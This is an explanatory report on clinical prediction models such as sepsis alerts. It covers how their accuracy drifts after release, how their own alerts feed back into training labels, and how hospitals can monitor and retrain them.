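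The team then draws 200 of a month's 1,000 records at random, whether or not they were flagged, and removes the model's output. Two experts label each record separately. If they disagree as often as the two doctors above, on 6% of patients, a third expert will have 12 cases to decide. Shah and colleagues' clinicians needed 18 minutes per case. At that rate, the first two experts would spend a total of 120 hours, so a small hospital may have to take a smaller sample or review less often.

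The sample shows how far to trust the other 800 records. If the experts' decisions differ from the hospital's labels in 10 of the 200 cases, or 5%, the remaining 800 probably contain about 40 wrong labels. Only about 80 of those 800 patients have sepsis, so if most of the errors are missed diagnoses, a third of the true cases could be labeled healthy in the training set. The team should therefore count errors separately for patients with and without sepsis and, before looking at the results, decide what error rate would stop the batch.

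Some cases will remain uncertain because the experts can't agree or a test result is still outstanding. The team holds these back from training but shouldn't delete them, because they are often the hardest cases, and a training set without them makes the task look easier than it is. When He and colleagues filtered their data, they favoured the least typical real records to preserve rare conditions. The team can list the held-back cases by ward and age group to see whether most come from one kind of patient, and return to each case when the diagnosis is known.

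The team stores the original label beside any later correction, together with the provenance fields. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the team can find all the records from it and retrain without those records.

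## How accuracy falls when patients, practice or data change

A model trained on carefully checked records can still lose accuracy after release, because the hospital around it keeps changing. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe the causes of this decline for an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. They warn that several causes often act at once, and that there is not yet a good way to work out how much of a decline each explains.

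### Where drift comes from

The simplest cause is a change in the patients. Suppose the example hospital starts admitting more people for planned surgery, and sepsis falls from 10% to 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, but the share of its alerts that are correct falls from 40% to 24%, as in the earlier example.

The predicted risks also become too high. The odds of sepsis have fallen from 1:9 to 1:19. If septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before, every patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.47. For a model that was well calibrated before, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% now has a true risk of 24%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 11%. The calibration intercept drops from 0 to about −0.75, while the slope and AUROC do not change.

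Prevalence can also rise. Many cancer screening programmes closed temporarily during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they reopened, they found more cancers, and more advanced ones, so models built on earlier patients needed new thresholds, according to Rotalinti and colleagues.

Changes in treatment alter what the same measurements mean. If doctors start giving antibiotics at the first sign of infection, fewer patients with a fever and a fast pulse go on to develop sepsis, and a model trained before the change will overestimate their risk. COVID-19 vaccination had a similar effect, because it made infected people less likely to die and early models had no input for vaccination. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which decision-support software trained on older hospital records predicted less accurately than software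 trained on recent ones. The review attributes the difference to changes in clinical practice.

Changes in equipment can shift the inputs even when the patients haven't changed. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast screening. After a minor software update to the mammography machines, the AI recalled three times as many women for further tests, although the AI itself had not changed. A change in laboratory methods could affect the sepsis model in the same way. If a new analyser reads lactate 10% too high, a patient whose true level is 1.9 mmol/L shows 2.1, which is above the usual cut-off of 2, and the model raises its risk estimate even though the patient is no sicker. The laboratory can catch this by running the same blood samples through both analysers before the switch.

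Coding and documentation affect the labels. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the definitions behind some codes changed, so a model trained on the old codes could give different results. Sepsis labels are especially vulnerable because sepsis has several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham group. They found that 5,832 visits met the definition most common in research, while 2,366 met the one used for US hospital quality reports. A hospital that switched from the first to the second could therefore record fewer than half as many sepsis cases with no change in its patients' health. The AUROC of the same set of scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94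 depending on the definition.

Better detection can make a condition look more common in patient records. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that recorded delirium became more common at a German heart and diabetes hospital at about the time staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it. The researchers discarded the records from before 2017 because many patients with delirium had probably been recorded as not having it.

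Finally, the data may be right but arrive too late. Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, advises against relying on its current sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan. If a hospital's laboratory slows down, this group grows and the model helps fewer patients, even though its scores for everyone else are as accurate as before.

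### Four systems that nobody updated

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, measured how the performance of four AI systems changed over time in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of follow-up. System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions.

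| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Both measures fell in every system, although System C's small loss of AUROC could be due to chance. In Systems A and B, AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, but the calibration slope was already well below 1.

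A model with a calibration slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0 understates risk for patients with low predictions and overstates it for those with high predictions. A predicted risk of 5% has log odds of −2.94. Multiplying by 0.7 gives −2.06, which converts to a true risk of about 11%. A predicted risk of 90% has log odds of 2.20, which become 1.54, or a true risk of about 82%. If a hospital sets its alert threshold at 10% so that staff see everyone whose risk is at least that high, they will not be alerted to patients with predicted risks between about 4% and 10%, whose true risks run from 10% to 18%.

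System A's intercept had also fallen, to −0.36. If its slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, then by the end of the study a predicted probability of 5% corresponded to an actual probability of about 8%, and a predicted 90% to about 77%.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than ranking, but System D is an exception. Its AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, when its calibration slope of 0.95 was still statistically compatible with 1. It ended with the largest loss of AUROC and the smallest loss of slope of any system. A hospital needs to track both measures, because a team that watched only the slope would have been slow to notice System D's decline.

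Kopanitsa also looked for factors associated with the falling slopes. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association, missing inputs scored from −0.42 (System A) to −0.21 (System D), and late data from −0.35 to −0.08. Changes in patient demographics scored from −0.06 to −0.03, indistinguishable from zero in all four systems. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. A hospital can count these gaps on the day they occur, whereas confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to arrive and the outpatient diagnoses took two to eight weeks.

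These results warrant caution because the study has one author and covers one organisation. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether a software upgrade or a reorganised ward explains a particular fall. The findings on missing data are associations, and two quantities that both worsen steadily will look related even if neither causes the other. A system followed for 24 months also provides only 24 monthly points. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis accounted for the passage of time, which reduces the problem of shared trends but doesn't remove it.

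Patient mix may also have looked unimportant because it barely changed. The prevalence of the outcome that System A predicts stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% throughout, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when prevalence halves. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution and cautions against treating the size of the declines as universal.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

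Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its best-known problems had two sources, only one of which was a change over time.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). The number of alerts rose 43% even though the number of patients fell 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

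The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the surge doesn't prove that the model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients, and even a perfect model would have flagged a larger share of them. But nurses still had more alerts to answer, correct or not. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19.

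The next year, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The developer's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

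Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone.

This study doesn't show drift, although people often cite it as an example. The stays dated from 2018 and 2019, soon after the model's release, and there is no earlier Michigan AUROC to compare with. The study shows that the model wasn't robust when used at another hospital and with another definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside tests of the first version.

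Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a different type that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Even so, at least 74% of the new version's alerts were false. Because all four health systems had tuned the new model, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new design.

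A threshold that works at one hospital may work poorly at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more of its septic patients.

Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one. Dutta and colleagues trained the new version on visits from early 2023, ran it silently from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. However, their weekly checks covered how well the model ranked patients and how precise its alerts were, so they could have missed the loss of calibration that Kopanitsa saw in the first six months.

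### Models that stayed accurate

Some models do not get worse when left unchanged for several years. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* follows a score that researchers froze in 2015. Its AUROC was 0.859 that year and 0.852 to 0.860 in the surveys up to 2023, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of the ideal. Only the intercept moved, in both directions. For every 100 suicide attempts the score predicted, about 83 occurred in 2017 and 102 in 2021. The score may have held up so well partly because a survey has no pending blood tests or new scanners.

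*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that researchers in Hong Kong trained on data from single years between 2008 and 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the model trained on ten-year-old data scored 0.852, and the best model, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881. The model trained on the oldest data did somewhat worse, but a hospital could reasonably have kept using it to rank patients.

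Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, on patients admitted up to four years after the training data ended. AUROC didn't change significantly for any condition at either hospital, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because they took the sepsis and delirium labels from discharge codes, and the kidney labels from laboratory values, which depend less on coding policy.

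The results probably overstate how well the models would work as early-warning tools. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was fullest. Most of the researchers also worked for Dedalus, a health software company testing its own models.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, an emergency department model trained on 2016 and 2017 data ranked patients slightly better over the next six years (an average AUROC of 0.875, up from 0.860). But its forecasts of the hospital's daily bed needs were off by 7.4 beds on average, compared with almost none in training. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, an unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its calibration error nearly quadrupled.

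Models don't always decay, and their ranking is often stable for years, but their calibration is less dependable. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury models in which ranking held steady while calibration worsened. In the suicide study, calibration shifted up and down instead of steadily declining.

A poor calibration slope isn't always a sign of drift, either. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a slope of only 0.58 in 152 later patients, whose characteristics and outcomes did not differ significantly from those of the patients used to build the model. A model that fitted its training data too closely would also be expected to have a slope well below 1, and it would have been overconfident from the start. A team can distinguish drift from overfitting only if it measured the slope on new patients before release,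 as Kopanitsa's organisation had done.

### When a detectable change matters to patients

A statistical test can show that a change is larger than chance would explain, but not whether it affects anyone's care. With enough data, almost any difference will be statistically significant. Suppose average lactate rises from 1.50 to 1.52 mmol/L between two groups of 100,000 patients each, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference is more than four standard errors, which is very strong evidence of drift, yet hardly any patients' alerts would change.

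Missing a real drop in accuracy is more dangerous than mistaking chance variation for one. If the sepsis model finds 80 of 100 cases in one batch of 1,000 patients and 70 of 100 in the next, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10. That is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the hospital would report no detected change, although the model missed ten more patients with sepsis.

The German study shows that a model can pass the tests while creating more work. At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, but the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. That is 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, nearly all of them false. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues still found no significant loss of *net benefit*, a measure that counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, giving each false alert less weight.

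The discount depends on the alert threshold. A hospital that alerts at a risk of 2.7%, as this model did, is in effect willing to accept about 36 false alarms to find one case. At that rate, 53 extra false alarms are as bad as missing one or two patients with sepsis. This weighting is fair if nurses can handle the extra work. If they start to ignore alerts, net benefit overstates the model's value, because the calculation assumes that staff act on every alert.

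Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A change in the population may take five to ten years, while a new guideline or device can alter a model's results within days or weeks. A sudden, large drop in the accuracy of a system that decides which patients are seen first may justify switching it off while the team investigates. A small, slow decline in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned update.

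The right remedy for a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then whether the labels have. If a hospital has only changed its definition of sepsis, for example, retraining the model before relabelling the old cases would teach it a mixture of two definitions.

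They recommend setting the limits for a warning and for action in advance, but give no universal numbers, since an error that is tolerable in screening may be intolerable in triage. Statistical charts can help a team see that a measure has changed, but clinicians have to decide how much change is too much, preferably in numbers of patients. For the example ward, clinicians might ask for a review if the model misses more than 25 of 100 septic patients or flags more than 250 of 1,000 patients.

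A model can stay within hospital-wide limits even when it gets much worse for one group. On surgical wards, the example model found only 16 of 30 septic patients. If that falls to 11 and its results on medical wards stay the same, the hospital total falls from 80 to 75 of 100, just within the limit of 25 missed cases. But the model would then miss nearly two-thirds of the septic patients on surgical wards, so those wards need their own limit.

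## How a model's own predictions corrupt the data it learns from

When staff act on a model's alerts, they change the records that will train its next version. New analysers, changed definitions and a different mix of patients also affect a hospital's data, but they would do so without a model.

Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes *performative*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and describes two opposite effects. A prediction can bring about the outcome it forecasts, as when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying. It can also prevent the outcome, as when a hospital follows up with a patient the model identified as at high risk of readmission and the patient stays well.

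### False alarms that become recorded cases

On the ward of 1,000, the model flags 200 patients, of whom 80 have sepsis and 120 don't. Suppose staff take blood cultures from all 200, start antibiotics and enter sepsis as the diagnosis, and nobody corrects the entries later. The records then list 220 cases: the 80 true ones that the model flagged, the 120 false alarms, and the 20 that the model missed and doctors found. All 200 alerts look correct, although only 40% are. Measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 91% (200 of 220) and measured specificity from 87% to 100%, so the model seems to have improved.

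Automation bias can help make a model's predictions *self-fulfilling*, and so can the treatment they prompt. Many research definitions of sepsis count an order for cultures and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection, so responding to a false alarm can help make the alarm look right.

Some models' wrong predictions lead doctors to act in ways that make them come true, for the patient as well as in the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Doctors withhold ECMO from such patients, who die, and the model retrained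 on records from 2020 to 2025 puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improved during those years, the records can't show that it would have helped these patients, because none of them received it.

### Prevented cases that look like false alarms

Now suppose that staff respond well to the alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80 flagged patients who would otherwise have developed it. The records list 40 flagged patients with sepsis and 20 unflagged ones. Only 20% of alerts look correct (40 of 200), and measured sensitivity falls to 67% (40 of 60). The model's measured performance has worsened, even though it ranks patients as well as before and 40 people avoided sepsis. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model in this *self-defeating* loop as a victim of its own success.

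Retraining on these records makes the model actually worse. The 40 patients who avoided sepsis had the fever, fast pulse and raised lactate that often precede it, but their records end without a sepsis diagnosis. A model fitted to these records will lower its average risk estimate for patients with these signs from 40% to 20%. If the hospital alerts at 30%, many of these patients will no longer set off an alert, staff won't treat them early, and sepsis cases will rise again. The model might relearn the danger signs in a later retraining, from the patients who fell ill in the meantime.

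Replacing one model with another causes the same problem. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes how a new risk score is miscalibrated if it replaces one that was already guiding treatment. On the example ward, the new model would learn a risk of 20% from patients whom the old model's alerts had protected. After the hospital switches the old model off, similar patients who don't get early treatment have a 40% risk.

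Both loops can run at once and hide each other's effects. If early treatment prevents 40 of the 80 true cases, and staff also record 40 of the 120 false alarms as sepsis, the records still show 80 cases.

| | Before release | Self-fulfilling loop | Self-defeating loop | Both, partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients recorded as septic | 80 | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Unflagged patients recorded as septic | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
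| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 91% | 67% | 80% |
| Measured specificity | 87% | 100% | 83% | 87% |

In the last column, every measure is the same as before release. Yet half of the flagged patients recorded as septic never had sepsis, and another 40 patients look healthy in the records only because staff treated them in time. A team watching these measures would see no reason to hold back the data.

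### A simulated loop in intensive care

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a self-fulfilling loop grows over many updates. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died, and the model predicted death from 47 features. In the simulation, clinicians move a patient predicted to die to palliative care, and the patient dies as a result. Only false alarms can change a label, because a patient wrongly predicted to live still gets treatment and dies anyway.

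Each round of the simulation has the same steps:

1. The model scores every patient in a new batch.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, the simulation changes the label to "died" with a set probability, which represents the clinicians' trust in the model. At full trust, every false alarm becomes a death.
3. All other labels stay as they were.
4. The model trains on the batch.
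5. The researchers reset the alert threshold so that the false positive rate, measured on the original training data and the altered batches, returns to its target, such as 20%.
6. They measure the false positive rate and AUROC on separate patients whose labels the simulation never alters.

At full trust, the false positive rate on the separate patients kept growing with the number of updates. In a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, AUROC stayed stable. Calibration worsened in a smaller test on artificial data and on the intensive-care records.

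Resetting the threshold in step 5 is enough to cause this, even if no weights change. On the example ward, the false positive rate is 13% (120 of 900). Once staff have recorded all 120 false alarms as sepsis, the records list 780 patients without it, none of whom the model flagged, so the measured false positive rate is 0%. A team that wants to keep the rate at 13% lowers the threshold until the model flags 104 of the 780. The model now flags 224 of the 900 patients who don't have sepsis, so the true rate is 25%. If the same thing happens with each new group of 1,000 patients, the true rate reaches 35% after the second update and 79% after the tenth. AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the scores stays the same. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the correct labels in the original training data slowed this process, while keeping the threshold fixed permanently amplified the effect.

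AUROC doesn't always stay stable. The researchers also tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the years in order. Without a feedback loop, a model updated every year clearly beat one trained only on the first two years, but with the loop, the model that was never updated did better. A hospital therefore can't tell whether regular retraining will help until it knows how strongly the model is affecting its own labels.

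The choice of update method also made a large difference:

| How the model updates | Data it uses | Growth in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One small adjustment | Latest batch only | Fastest |
| Full retraining | Past year only | Among the fastest |
| One small adjustment | Everything since release | Fast at first, then close to full retraining on all data |
| One small adjustment | Everything, including the original training data | Slowest |
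| Full retraining | Everything, including the original training data | Slowest |

This ordering conflicts with advice for ordinary drift. Nestor and colleagues had found that retraining on the past year's data was the best way to adapt after the same Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008. Recent data reflect current practice best, but they also contain the most labels that the model has influenced.

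False positives grew more slowly when simulated clinicians followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time, and otherwise used their own judgement, than when they always followed it. Varying the clinicians' own false positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference. In another version, trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with XGBoost but not with the random forest, because the simulation set trust according to the model's errors on the original training patients. As the random forest's threshold rose, it made fewer errors on those patients, so trust went up while performance on new patients got worse. Real clinicians could likewise overtrust a model if they judge it by a validation report from before its release.

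Adam and colleagues suggest testing whether sensitivity in the update data has risen significantly since release. On the example ward, the self-fulfilling loop would raise it from 80% to 91%. The test would miss the loop if prevented cases brought the figure back down to 80%, as in the last column of the earlier table. The researchers describe their study as a worst-case analysis, and the assumption that every wrongly flagged survivor dies is extreme, so the results are more useful for comparing update methods than for predicting how fast a real model would decline.

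### Error amplification

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines which design choices make the self-fulfilling loop worse. It defines *error amplification* as a cycle in which a model's errors corrupt future labels and each update reinforces those errors, until the model predicts its own output instead of the patient's outcome. The definition excludes correct predictions that prevent an outcome, because these need different remedies.

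Error amplification doesn't show up in a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model on live patients but hides its output from the staff treating them, because hidden output can't change care or records. The researchers therefore simulated error amplification with the Boston data, along with non-medical data on incomes and credit risk, and assumed that every false alarm changed a label.

The threshold mattered a great deal. Developers often choose the one that maximises the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against the share of alerts that are correct. On the Boston data, this gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower initial F1 score cut that rate to 9% and gave a better average AUROC in the years after 2002. In a large neural network, this threshold also ended up with the higher F1 score. The researchers recommend simulating several updates on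 held-back data and choosing the threshold with the best average performance over time.

Correcting labels worked better than raising the threshold. A model with a 20% false positive rate and half its errors corrected deteriorated less than one with a 10% rate and no corrections, even though both started with roughly the same number of wrong labels. Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms with scores just above the old threshold, whereas correcting a random half also removes some of the model's most confident errors. On the example ward, having experts review a random 60 of the 120 false alarms would therefore help more than raising the threshold enough to remove 60.

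More complex models were also more vulnerable. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although it performed better when the labels were clean. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that stop a network from memorising its training data, substantially reduced the damage. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference.

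When the researchers kept all past data, updating the model every 500 records gave about the same results as updating it every 2,500. But with a sliding window that discarded older records, frequent updates did much worse, because altered labels eventually made up a large part of the window.

If every false alarm becomes a recorded case, a team can estimate how many labels are wrong. It multiplies the number of patients recorded as healthy by the false positive rate from before release, then divides by one minus that rate. On the example ward, this gives 780 × 0.133 / 0.867, or about 120. Identifying which labels are wrong is much harder. Adam and colleagues tried methods that remove a record and check whether the model improves, or that look for low-confidence predictions. On the credit data, none of them found the altered labels better than chance. Because the model produced these errors,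 they fit the pattern it has learned, whereas random labelling errors contradict it.

### The Mount Sinai simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the self-defeating loop in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients at the Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*.

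The researchers first tested retraining. They divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period to predict death, and applied it to the next. They changed "died" to "survived" for a set share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if an alert had led staff to save them. They then retrained the model, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and moved on to the next period, leaving the changed labels in place.

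When 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, a single retraining cut AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. That drop in specificity means 657 false alarms instead of 504 for every 900 patients who survive. The decline levelled off after two or three retrainings. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.48, compared with 0.60 when the model had no influence on the labels.

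The 5% figure covers only the prevented deaths. The researchers also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model did not flag, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients it correctly predicted would survive. If 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data from the same hospital, then among 1,000 patients the simulation turns four or five deaths into survivals and about four survivals into deaths. The neglected patients may harm the model more, because they add patients with fairly normal measurements to the recorded deaths. This could help explain why raising the share of prevented deaths tenfold, to 50%, lowered average specificity only a little further, from 0.48 to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining also impairs a model when there is little or no neglect, but the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 includes the effect of neglect.

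In a second scenario, developers later build a model to predict a different outcome. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps staff prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The Mount Sinai training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When 5% of the kidney model's correct alerts succeeded, 18 of these deaths became survivals, and at 50%, 185 did. A mortality model trained on the altered records had an AUROC of 0.83 at worst, compared with 0.86 on the original ones. Specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% rate and 0.54 at the 50% rate. These losses are smaller than those from retraining, but the team that builds the mortality model may not know the kidney model exists.

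The third scenario used both models at the same time. If a doctor gives fluids because of a kidney alert, the patient's condition changes, and a mortality prediction from an hour earlier no longer describes the patient. The researchers counted such predictions as invalid. When staff followed 10% of correct alerts, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid, out of 23,053. When they followed 75%, 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 mortality predictions became invalid, and the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, which they warn is expensive. The scenario assumes that any treatment invalidates the other model's prediction, so it probably overstates the problem for treatments with small effects.

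### Accurate models that harm patients

Even without retraining, a model can make its own accuracy figures misleading by changing how patients are treated. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that a model can keep or even improve its AUROC after release while making patients worse off (*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, 2025).

One example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to give it only to patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

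In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die. AUROC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups is now larger.

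A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the model is helping patients. If the alert were the sepsis model's only output, its AUROC would be the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The self-defeating loop would lower the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75 while preventing 40 cases of sepsis. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this decline would lose a treatment programme that works.

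How to read a change in AUROC therefore depends on what the hospital did before and what the model changed:

| Change in treatment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone was treated; now only patients with a good predicted outcome are | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody was treated; now patients with a good predicted outcome are | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone was treated; now only high-risk patients are | Beneficial | Harmful |
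| Nobody was treated; now high-risk patients are | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis alert belongs in the last row if it gives high-risk patients an early treatment that nobody received before. These results hold only in a simple setting where the model uses one feature with two values, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments that nobody tested properly, and don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

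Poor calibration after release shows that something has changed, but not whether the model is helping or harming patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. A model that saves patients also becomes miscalibrated, because more of them survive than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has not improved anyone's outcome, because for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference.

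Some of the declines in the previous section may therefore have a benign explanation. By the end of Kopanitsa's study, the model that predicted intensive-care admissions was overestimating risk overall, which would happen if its alerts were preventing admissions. But the share of patients admitted to intensive care hardly changed over the two years, so the alerts probably didn't prevent many. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise a similar question about the University of Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model. The answer depends on whether staff were acting on the model's alerts during the study.

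### Evidence from working hospitals

Adam and Vaid measured the losses in simulations on real records, while Balcarcel and van Amsterdam used hypothetical patients. Adam and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis from outside medicine, in which Malik found that the property website Zillow's price estimates amplified errors in house prices, especially when the estimates were too high.

The closest thing to an observed case in medicine is CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the hospital could safely retrain it. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30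 and disagreed with 34. Agreement with an alert was associated with action afterwards, so many of the alerts probably had little effect.

The researchers then simulated the effects of retraining, assuming that alerts saved 10%, 30% or 50% of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. The 10% scenario was closest to what they had observed. They conclude that each retraining lowers CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but that the losses add up. Five retrainings at just under 2% each could lower it by almost 10%.

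This loss is much smaller than the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, even though CHARTwatch's alerts seem to prevent a larger share of outcomes. The two studies used different patients, and Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect. The Toronto estimate is more relevant to a hospital planning an update because it draws on observed alerts. But it comes from a conference poster about one model, and the retraining was simulated.

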